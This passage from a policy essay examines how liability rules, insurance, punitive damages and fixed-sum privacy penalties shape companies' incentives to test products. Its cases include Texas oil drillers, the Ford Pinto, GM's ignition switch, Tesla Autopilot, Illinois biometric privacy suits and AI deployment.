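| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Many of these companies were tiny, and a fifth of Texas producers had less than $27,000 in annual revenue. The requirement drove out many small drillers but hardly any large ones, which could already pay for the damage they might do.

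Companies that left the industry after the requirement also left fewer "orphan" wells, which are wells left unplugged by a driller that went out of business. These wells may leak. Among all but the largest fifth of companies, those leaving the industry abandoned about nine orphan wells for every 100 leases they had operated before the requirement, and about three after it. Rule violations fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

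Some of this improvement came from better practices and some from the departure of drillers with the worst records. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. An insurance requirement for AI might similarly change who deploys risky systems as well as how carefully they test them. It could also drive out small deployers whose systems were worth having.

Texas did not solve the problem for good, and by April 2026 it had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One reason may be that wells change hands as they run dry. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells were especially likely to pass to low-value firms, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. Their data come from Texas,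 California, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). A requirement that looks adequate when a large company owns a well may therefore be too weak once a small company has to plug it.

### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to insure voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Insurance therefore has to be compulsory to reach the companies that most need it.

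Whether compulsory liability insurance makes these firms more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to lose $1,000, and reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $100. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can observe the precaution and adjust the premium, the same reduction in risk saves them $500 in premiums.

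If the insurer cannot observe how much care a firm takes, the premium stays the same however careful the firm is, and insurance weakens the firm's incentive to take care. The insurer will pay for much of the harm, and the premium has already used up some of the money the firm could lose. In Shavell's 1986 model, compulsory cover for the full harm then leads the firm to take no care at all.

AI testing lies somewhere between these cases. An insurer can ask to see a test report, but it would need to run its own tests to know whether the deployer chose easy questions. Even a good initial test may be of little use to the insurer after the deployer changes the model or its instructions.

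The state could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do something dangerous. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, because unlike insurance it doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care. But it shuts out companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude some owners who would gladly pay the $100,000 and run the plant reasonably well. For AI, a high minimum would favour the largest technology companies, whether or not they tested their systems more carefully.

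Shavell also discusses safety regulation, criminal penalties, and making parent companies liable, which the *Bestfoods* decision made harder. Prison can deter managers whose company has no assets left to lose, but it is expensive for society.

### What insurers do about AI

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways besides adjusting prices that insurers can make customers safer: making them pay part of each loss, monitoring them, refusing cover to those with poor practices, and paying for safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

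These efforts have to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay, and they don't always. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. An insurer that gave a discount for any test report would make it easy for customers to tick boxes.

Trout expects insurers to improve safety most where other incentives are weakest, above all for rare disasters that harm people outside the company's market. Insurers usually add less for small, frequent harms to customers, such as losses from a chatbot's faulty advice, because competition and reputation already encourage companies to prevent them. But insurers can still help when customers cannot judge safety themselves, as with an airline's chatbot. By testing the chatbot and publishing a certificate, an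 insurer could help a careful airline prove that the chatbot's answers are reliable.

For the most advanced AI, Trout recommends compulsory insurance that covers only catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI companies it covers, would have the expertise to assess them and a reason to fund research that helps them all. A company could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout considers a broad requirement with shallow cover a worse choice, which counts against extending the scheme to every business that uses a chatbot.

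Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks in ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. A deployer may therefore no longer be able to assume that its usual policy covers a chatbot's mistakes. Specialists sell separate cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before agreeing to cover it.

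An insurance exclusion gives a deployer with enough money more reason to test, because it will have to pay for its mistakes itself. The exclusion changes almost nothing for a deployer with very little money, but the victims lose the insurer's payment. Separate cover can encourage both deployers to test if its price depends on the results, but the poorer one is unlikely to buy it unless the law or a business customer requires it.

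### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

Some possible disasters are too large even for insurers to cover. Weil has proposed that courts deal with these risks by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that the company would pay for the danger it had created while it still had the money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $5 billion releases a system with a weakness that has a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. The same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first. If a court added $2 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $200 million, equal to the expected harm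 from the disaster. A precaution that halved both risks would then save the developer about $100 million, instead of $2.5 million without the punitive damages.

The proposal would be hard for courts to apply because they would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that did not occur. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct, while Weil would base them on the risk. The incentive works only if the precautions that prevent minor accidents also prevent disasters. A developer that learned to prevent only the minor accidents would avoid the punitive damages and leave the larger danger in place.

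The method also doesn't help much when disasters come with little warning. If the chance of a minor accident were 2% instead of 10%, the court would have to award $10 billion, twice what the developer owns.

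## Product-defect cases and what companies knew

Statistical studies can show that companies became more careful after a change in the law, but they rarely show why. Lawsuits and investigations sometimes do, because they force companies to hand over dated test results, memos and minutes. These records can show who knew about a defect, when they knew, and what a repair would have cost. They cannot show how often penalties work, because a company that repairs a dangerous part for fear of a lawsuit usually isn't sued over it. Nearly all the famous cases are therefore ones in which the threat of penalties failed to deter the company.

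### The Ford Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto, a small car, in 1968. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the company wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000, and based much of the engineering on the styling. As a result, the fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests, rear impacts at 21 miles per hour caused bolts and other parts to puncture the tank, and fuel leaked out. Cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank, a stronger rear structure or a tank above the axle passed similar tests.

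Ford ran these tests partly to see whether the Pinto would meet a federal safety rule proposed for 1972. The prospect of regulation therefore led to informative tests before anyone had sued, but not to a repair. In an April 1971 report, Ford's engineers recommended saving $10.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add a bladder or a protective "flak suit" to the tanks of several models. They also reported that, after seven more crash tests, moving the tanks looked unnecessary, so testing was useful even to a company looking for the cheapest way to comply.

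In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The court listed design changes that would have cost a few dollars each. A $15.30 package of changes would have made the fuel tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit the Pinto. Fitting the package to two million Pintos, roughly the number on the road by 1977, would have cost about $31 million.

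A jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages in 1978. Actual damages came to $2.5 million for him and $560,000 for Gray's family, after deductions for money they had received from others. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that figure. Fitting the $15.30 package to every Pinto would have cost a quarter of the jury's award, but about nine times the reduced award.

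Ford argued that even $3.5 million was too much, but the appeal court called the sum "far from excessive as a deterrent". It was about 0.05% of the company's net worth and 0.4% of its 1976 profit. The percentages printed in the opinion are roughly ten times too small. A regulatory fine would have been smaller, because federal law limited fines to $800,000 for a related series of offences. The court allowed punitive damages partly because such fines were weak.

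Ford recalled the Pinto in June 1978. Lawyers preparing cases against the company had given information to a campaign group, the Center for Auto Safety, which asked the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate. According to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), NHTSA opened an investigation in August 1977, and Ford agreed to the recall shortly before a television programme about the car. The recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles and added a plastic shield to protect the tank from the bolts. The court had put the cost of such a shield at $2.35 a car.

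New cars had already changed, because a federal rule required 1977 models to withstand a rear impact at 30 miles per hour. For the older cars, the investigation, the bad publicity and the verdict all came within about ten months, so it is impossible to say which persuaded Ford. Lawsuits can also hurt a company before any verdict. Viscusi and Joni Hersch studied 29 product liability cases and found that share prices fell after newspapers reported pending lawsuits, as well as after courts awarded damages.

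### The disputed memo

The Pinto is best known for a different document, a Ford cost-benefit analysis that Mother Jones printed in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). The magazine's *Pinto Madness* (1977) claimed that Ford had waited eight years to make the car safer because the analysis showed that the changes would not pay. Ford's analysts estimated that stopping certain fuel leaks would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit was $49.5 million. An $11 change to each of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million.

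Ford prepared the memo for NHTSA in 1973, after the Pinto had gone on sale. It was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not the position of the Pinto's tank, and it covered several times as many vehicles as there were Pintos. Ford took the value of a life from the agency's figures. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the popular account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991).

Schwartz also compared the Pinto's safety record with those of other cars. In the figures that *Polishing up the Pinto* takes from his article, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's overall death rate was also below the average for subcompact cars in 1975 and 1976.

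These figures do not clear Ford, because the Pinto's death rate in rear-end crashes with fire, the kind Ford's tests had shown to be dangerous, was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars. The comparison is imprecise, partly because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine rather than its fuel tank at the back. The case against Ford also did not depend on the memo. The appeal court relied on the crash tests, the 1971 report and the evidence of Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, who testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. The passage the court reprinted from the 1971 report includes the savings from delay but no estimate of deaths.

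Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that companies should compare the costs and benefits of safety openly, but with a much higher value for each life than carmakers had used. Carmakers had relied on the sums courts award for a death, which mainly compensate families for their losses. Viscusi prefers a figure based on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive $910 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they receive $9.1 million in total for one expected death.

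The higher value would have reversed the memo's conclusion. With the other figures unchanged, the $11 modification was worth making if a life was valued at more than about $690,000, or roughly $3.6 million in 2013 prices. On this view, Ford's mistake was undervaluing the lives rather than doing the calculation at all.

### General Motors' ignition switch

Viscusi thinks that juries' hostility to such calculations led carmakers to stop making them. In 1999, a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors (GM) over a fuel-tank fire, although a judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1 billion. He sees this effect in GM's handling of a faulty ignition switch. A 315-page investigation that GM commissioned mentions no safety study of the switch or of any other part of the car. GM had told employees to avoid the word "defect". Employees used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting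 to something that nobody intended to do.

The culture of silence is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Fear of juries might explain it, much as Wagner blames liability for chemical companies' failure to do research. So might cost-cutting and poor communication between departments.

The ignition switch in some GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. When GM settled a criminal case in 2015, it admitted that its engineers had known in 2002 that the switch did not meet the company's specification. Drivers soon reported stalling, but GM treated this as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. An engineer approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, which made the change hard to trace. By about spring 2012, some employees knew that the switch could disable the airbags. GM did not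 begin the recall until February 2014.

Accounts of what GM knew therefore give different dates. *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (Barajas, 2014) reports GM's admission that it had known of the problem for more than ten years. GM had known about the loose switch for that long, but the criminal case concerned its silence after employees connected the switch to the airbags.

A private lawsuit helped expose the defect. Brooke Melton died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued GM. Their engineering expert took old and new switches apart and discovered the unrecorded change. The family's lawyers questioned GM's engineer about it in 2013, months before the recall.

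The company paid several penalties and settlements.

| Payment | Amount | Reason | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fine, May 2014 | $35 million | GM did not report the defect in time | GM had to meet NHTSA every month to discuss its safety reforms |
| Victims' fund, 2014–15 | About $595 million | 124 deaths and 275 injuries | Victims received money without proving fault, but gave up the right to sue |
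| Criminal settlement, September 2015 | $900 million | GM hid the defect from NHTSA and misled buyers | An independent monitor reviewed GM's safety practices |
| Settlement of private lawsuits, September 2015 | $575 million, including about $275 million for deaths and injuries | Claims by victims and shareholders | Many of the remaining lawsuits ended |

GM's $35 million fine was for reporting the faulty switch late, not for the switch itself or for inadequate testing. Carmakers had to report a safety defect within five working days. NHTSA's agreement with GM describes the $35 million as the maximum for a related series of violations, so once GM had reached that limit, further delay could not increase the fine. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* calls it the largest fine NHTSA had ever imposed over a recall. It came to about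 $13 for each of the 2.6 million cars.

At Viscusi's value of $9.1 million a life, the 13 deaths then linked to the switch would have justified a penalty of $118 million. The victims' fund eventually accepted 124 deaths, which would raise the penalty to $1.1 billion. Congress increased the maximum fine to $105 million in 2015, still far below both the criminal settlement and the victims' fund.

Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims* notes that the agreement under which GM paid the fine left the company and its employees open to other civil and criminal claims. GM argued that its 2009 bankruptcy had freed the reorganised company from many claims over older cars. A federal appeals court rejected much of that argument in 2016 because GM had not told the owners about the defect.

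GM changed its behaviour before it paid the largest sums. In 2014 it dismissed 15 employees and recalled about 29 million vehicles for various defects. Prosecutors and Congress were already investigating, so the threat of punishment, the publicity, or both may have influenced GM. The size of each payment is therefore weak evidence of how much it contributed to the change.

### Why a company might delay a recall

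After announcing the recall, GM faced a much larger bill than the penalty the regulator could have imposed for keeping quiet. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, explains how this can discourage recalls. A recall prevents some future harm, but customers, lawyers and juries may also treat it as an admission that the product was defective all along. According to Ben-Shahar, nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the 2001 recall, but nearly 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year.

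Suppose a drug has been on sale for one year and could stay on sale for another. Each year's patients suffer $10 million in harm from heart attacks, $8 million of it caused by the drug. The second year's supply is worth $7 million to patients, and they would pay that much for it. That is less than the harm the drug would cause, so the company should withdraw it.

If the company continues selling the drug, it earns $7 million and pays $8 million in damages for each year, a net loss of $9 million. If it withdraws the drug, juries blame it for all of the first year's heart attacks and it pays $10 million. It therefore loses less by leaving the drug on the market. The company should withdraw the drug when

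V < πL,

but it does so only when

V < L[π(1 + α) − α].

Here V is the value of future sales, L is the total harm among future customers, and π is the share of that harm the product causes, which is also the share the company pays for if it keeps quiet. Past sales are α times as large as future sales. In the example, the company should withdraw the drug if future sales are worth less than $8 million, but it does so only if they are worth less than $6 million.

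The problem grows the longer a product has been on sale, because a recall then leads to more claims from past customers. After four years in this example, the company would never withdraw the drug voluntarily, so it would have no reason to pay for a study of the risk.

Ben-Shahar concludes that courts should reduce liability after a recall. The paper also concludes that raising damages would make the problem worse, but that depends on how many past customers a recall would alert. In the one-year example, doubling all damages would make the company withdraw the drug, because continuing to sell it would cost $25 million and stopping would cost $20 million. If the drug had been on sale for five years, higher damages would give the company more reason to keep quiet.

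Courts could reduce damages after a recall by the share of claims for harm that the product did not cause, but they would have to estimate that share. Ben-Shahar also considers barring claimants from using the recall as evidence of a defect, as a US rule of evidence already does for many safety measures taken after an accident. This would only partly help, because the announcement would still alert victims. Punitive damages for deliberate delay could encourage companies to recall products sooner, but courts would need to know what the company had learned and when. The GM investigations established some of those dates, but only after many people had died.

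The model fits drugs better than cars. Withdrawing a drug cannot undo the harm to patients who have already taken it, but repairing cars already sold prevents accidents and so reduces future claims from past customers. A chatbot's wrong answers are more like the drug, because correcting the chatbot protects future customers but does nothing for those who have already lost money. Since a deployer can correct the chatbot without announcing it, fear of lawsuits may not prevent the correction, but it may keep the deployer from telling past customers that they can claim.

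### The Tesla verdict

In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for a dropped phone. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but drivers still had to watch the road.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assessed the actual damages at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for 33% of them, or about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. As the Pinto case showed, the amount a company finally pays may be very different from the jury's award.

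The claimants argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose fines, had warned Tesla about the second problem in 2017. After an earlier fatal crash in Florida, it recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Testing Autopilot on suitable roads would not have resolved the claimants' objection, because the danger lay partly in where and how people used it.

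Tesla made some important changes before the verdict, so the verdict could not have caused them, though the pending lawsuits and investigations may have contributed. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to give drivers more warnings to pay attention. In 2024 it added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced Full Self-Driving system.

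The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, about as long as Grimshaw had waited. A software company may replace its product many times in that time, so managers deciding how much to test the next version will have few verdicts on recent versions to guide them. But the European Union's new product liability rules explicitly cover software and should eventually produce more cases.

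## Privacy class actions with fixed sums per violation

Ford, GM and Tesla faced lawsuits over deaths or serious injuries, but an employer that scans a worker's fingerprint without permission may cause no loss that a court could measure. Hartzog's *BIPA*, an essay on Illinois's biometric privacy law, explains that claims over such conduct usually fail because most intrusions affect many people slightly and the victims often cannot tell which company was responsible.

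Fixed sums avoid this problem. They also let people sue before anything worse happens, which matters for fingerprints and faces because people can't replace them the way they can a stolen password. But the legislature has to guess in advance what a violation is worth. The total also depends heavily on how courts count violations, and Illinois has tried two ways of counting them.

### The Illinois law

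Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008, after a company that held thousands of shoppers' fingerprints for use in payments went bankrupt. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) lists five main duties that the Act places on companies. A company must publish a policy for destroying biometric data, obtain consent before collecting them, obtain consent before sharing them, never sell them, and store them with the care that is standard in its industry. Only the last duty sets a standard for how well a company must secure the data. A claimant can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if it is greater.

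Nobody sued under the Act until 2015. Lawsuits increased sharply after January 2019, when the state's highest court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that a mother could sue over a theme park's scan of her 14-year-old son's thumb without showing any other harm. Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, counted 9 new lawsuits in 2018, 134 in 2019 and 209 in 2020. The penalty was $1,000 or $5,000 per violation throughout, but it attracted few lawsuits while claimants were unsure whether they had to prove harm.

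Latrina Cothron, a White Castle restaurant manager, had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay slips and use a computer. She claimed that the company did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation, as was every transmission of a scan to the vendor that checked it. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million each.

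The table applies this method of counting to an employer whose 1,000 workers each scan a finger twice a day without having consented. It assumes 250 working days a year and goes back five years, the time limit the same court confirmed in another case that month.

| Way of counting | Violations | Total at $1,000 each | Total at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each scan | 2.5 million | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
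| Each worker | 1,000 | $1 million | $5 million |

Claims over sending the scans to a vendor could double these figures.

The majority thought that a company would have little reason to correct a violation if repeating it cost nothing. The dissenting judges argued that workers lose their privacy only once, at the first scan, and that counting every scan would encourage them to delay suing while the damages grew. Both arguments have some force. If the employer in the table owes one payment per worker, it owes nothing more for scanning its existing workers again. New recruits would still add to the bill, though, and a court might treat a knowing violation as reckless. If every scan counts, each working day costs at least another $2 million, but an employer worth $50 million would be unable to pay any further damages after 25 days.

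In August 2024 Illinois amended the Act so that repeatedly collecting the same data from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, with at most one payment. The amendment also allowed companies to obtain consent by electronic signature. It did not specify whether the new count applied to lawsuits already under way, and federal judges disagreed. One judge ruled that the new count did apply to those lawsuits, then reversed her decision four months later.

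On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the 2024 amendment to BIPA applies to pending cases, settling the question for federal courts in its region. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed the remedy but not what companies were allowed to do. The law firm Levenfeld Pearlstein notes that the Illinois Supreme Court will have the final say and could rule differently.

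Some cases may now go to state court, where the federal ruling is not binding. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* notes that courts may have to reassess whether they have federal jurisdiction. Class actions commonly reach federal court by claiming more than $5 million. With one payment each, the 1,000 workers in the table could claim at most $5 million, so they would not qualify by this route.

### From billions to settlements

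The first BIPA case to reach a jury concerned truck drivers who had to scan their fingerprints to enter BNSF's rail yards. In 2022 the jury found 45,600 violations, one for each driver, and the court awarded $5,000 for each, or $228 million in total. A judge cancelled the award in June 2023 and ordered a new trial on damages, citing the White Castle opinion's statement that judges have discretion over the amount. BNSF then settled for $75 million, according to *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025).

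White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million. Facebook had already agreed to pay $650 million for using face recognition to suggest whom users should tag in photos. The table compares these settlements with what the companies might have owed.

| Company | People in the class | Possible damages | Settlement | Settlement per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Castle | About 9,500 | $17 billion (its own estimate, counting each scan) | $9.4 million | $990 |
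| BNSF | 45,600 | $228 million (at $5,000 each) | $75 million | $1,640 |
| Facebook | About 6.9 million | $34.5 billion (at $5,000 each) | $650 million | $94 |

White Castle's possible damages per worker were hundreds of times BNSF's, yet it paid less per person. Counting each scan as a separate violation therefore seems to have affected the headline damages much more than the payments. Three settlements are too few to prove this, and White Castle settled in the year of the amendment. But neither side could have expected a restaurant chain to pay $17 billion, especially after the Illinois Supreme Court wrote that nothing in the Act suggested an intent to destroy businesses financially.

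Most class members receive nothing because they never file a claim. The median claim rate is 9%, according to court documents that Harger cites. In the eight consumer settlements she examined, claimants received $506 on average, while each law firm received an average of $11.5 million per case. Harger wrote the study for Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group, and presents these figures as evidence that the Act mainly benefits lawyers. But deterrence depends more on the company's total payment than on who receives it. The fees also give lawyers a reason to bring cases that no single worker could afford to pursue.

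### What companies changed

No published study seems to have measured how companies handled biometric data before and after these rulings, so the evidence on deterrence consists of individual companies' decisions. Researchers have mostly counted lawsuits, industries and settlements. Fensom and colleagues, for example, classified 909 federal cases by type of data and claimant. A better test of deterrence would compare employers' consent forms, data storage and use of fingerprint clocks in Illinois with those in a neighbouring state before and after 2019.

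Employers could usually comply by having workers sign a form. Harger found that 88% of the lawsuits concerned biometric time clocks, and Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Timekeeping Traps in Illinois* notes that workers in these cases complained of missing notice and consent, not misuse of their data. For the employer in the first table, a $20,000 consent procedure would be worth buying once the chance of having to pay $1 million exceeded 2%. Even the smaller way of counting violations is therefore enough to justify the paperwork, though a signed form doesn't make the stored fingerprints harder to steal.

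Some technology companies kept products or features out of Illinois. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022) reports that in Illinois Google switched off an app feature that used people's selfies, as well as a home camera's recognition of familiar faces, and that Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there. Meta disabled some photo and video filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022. The difficulty of getting consent is probably part of the reason. An employer can ask every worker to sign a form, but a company that sells doorbell cameras cannot get a written release from everyone who approaches a customer's house.

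The clearest response came from Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photos from the internet to build a face-search service. In May 2020 it told an Illinois court that it was cancelling the accounts of all its private customers. Hartzog reports that the company hoped to avoid both large damages and an injunction, a court order to stop. The decision ended a risky use that Clearview could not have made lawful with a consent form, because it had no contact with the people in the photos.

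Facebook deleted more than a billion face templates, the numerical descriptions it used to recognise people, in the same year a court approved its settlement. Jay Edelson, a lawyer who brought the case, told The Record that the lawsuit had changed the company's conduct worldwide. Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation when it announced the deletion, so the lawsuit was probably one of several causes.

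The Act has given companies less reason to build more private systems. Apple argued that its photo app created face templates only on the user's own device, but a federal court let the case continue because users could not switch the feature off. Yew and Xiang warn that even software for blurring faces might violate the Act, because it must first locate the eyes, nose and mouth. An appeals court changed this somewhat in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), holding that the Act did not cover numerical "face signatures" that could not identify anyone. Companies now gain something by making data less identifying. Ferrero objects to later rulings in which courts considered only whether the company collecting the data could identify the person. A company could then escape liability by not collecting names, even if another company could easily supply them.

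BIPA can also make it more expensive to test face-analysis software for bias. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and IBM responded by publishing a dataset of a million varied faces. Illinois residents sued IBM over the dataset, and then sued Microsoft and Amazon for using it. Microsoft and Amazon eventually won because their conduct had too little connection with Illinois. Still, a company needs many faces to check its software for bias, and under BIPA it may need a signed release for each one.

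### Harm, arbitration and judges' discretion

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court limited claims for damages in federal court to people who have suffered concrete harm. The credit-reporting company TransUnion sold businesses a service that checked their customers against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. Checking birth dates as well would have removed many of the false matches.

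The class had 8,185 members, but TransUnion had sent the false alerts to businesses for only 1,853 of them in the relevant period. The Court ruled 5–4 that the other 6,332 could not claim damages for the alerts in their files. A lower court had set damages at about $4,900 each, so the ruling cut the possible total from about $40 million to $9 million. Total damages now depend more on how many people have false information about them sent to others. A company that discovers an error before anyone sees the result may owe nothing in federal court, which gives it a reason to test early.

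State courts can set their own rules, and Illinois still requires no harm beyond the violation itself. Before *TransUnion*, federal appeals courts had also accepted that collecting biometric data without consent is a real injury. They have been stricter about some other privacy claims. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), one dismissed a case over software that recorded a visitor's clicks and movements on a pet-supply website, because the visitor had not shown concrete harm.

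Companies can avoid many class actions by putting arbitration clauses in their contracts. These clauses send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and usually require each customer to bring a claim individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who complained about a $30.22 charge on a phone advertised as free. In 2018, the Court allowed employers to use similar clauses with their workers. Few people will go to arbitration over $30, so a company with such a clause can expect to keep most of what it gains from small violations.

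Fixed sums partly restore the threat, because a $5,000 claim may be worth bringing alone. Lawyers can also file thousands of individual claims at once. When tens of thousands of Samsung customers filed claims over biometric data, the arbitration organisation asked the company for more than $4 million in initial fees. Samsung refused to pay, and in 2024 a federal appeals court declined to force it. An arbitration clause works best for an AI deployer when its customers have accounts, because a person who phones a restaurant and reaches an AI assistant has usually not agreed to any terms.

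Judges can also award less than the fixed sum. According to Sidley, the appeals court in *Clay* treated BIPA's amounts as maximums and described any award as discretionary. This protects small employers from ruinous awards over a missing form. But it makes the penalty harder to predict, so a company deciding whether to comply can no longer calculate it by multiplying $1,000 by the number of its workers.

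### AI chat tools and pirated books

Lawyers have used the same approach to sue over AI chat and phone tools under California's wiretapping law. Courts let the claims over calls to Domino's and Verizon proceed, but did not decide whether the vendors had broken the law. California's recent amendment did not end such claims, so companies still faced the risk of these suits in late 2026. It is also unclear how the law applies to websites. In October 2025, federal judge Vince Chhabria called its language a "total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it.

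A voice assistant that analyses callers' voices to identify them may create a second liability in Illinois. Only 7% of the federal BIPA cases that Fensom and colleagues studied involved voiceprints, but the number had risen since 2016 as more people sued over chatbots, call centres and personal assistants. A deployer can reduce both risks by asking for consent at the start of a call and forbidding the vendor to use the recording for its own purposes.

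The largest AI settlement based on fixed sums is about copyright, not privacy. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for downloading millions of books from pirate websites. US copyright law sets damages of at least $750 per work in ordinary cases, and up to $150,000 if the violation is wilful. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on the books was lawful, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, roughly $3,100 each, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025.

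Damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. With a trial only months away, a company could not safely assume a jury would choose a figure near the bottom. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued in 2024, so their lawsuit did not cause that change, though earlier suits against other AI companies may have contributed. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to check where their training data come from, but not to test their models.

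### When hackers steal the data

After a data breach, customers usually sue for negligence and have to show a loss or a serious risk of one. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had failed to fix a known weakness in its software. The 2019 settlement provided up to $425 million for consumers, less than $3 for each person whose data was stolen. BNSF paid more than 500 times as much per person for collecting drivers' fingerprints without the required consent, although nobody had shown that the fingerprints had been stolen or misused.

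This difference gives companies poor priorities. If they respond to the penalties, they will be much more careful about forms than about hackers. Sasha Romanosky estimated in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016) that a typical incident cost a company less than $200,000, about 0.4% of its annual revenue. He concluded that many companies might have little financial reason to spend more on security.

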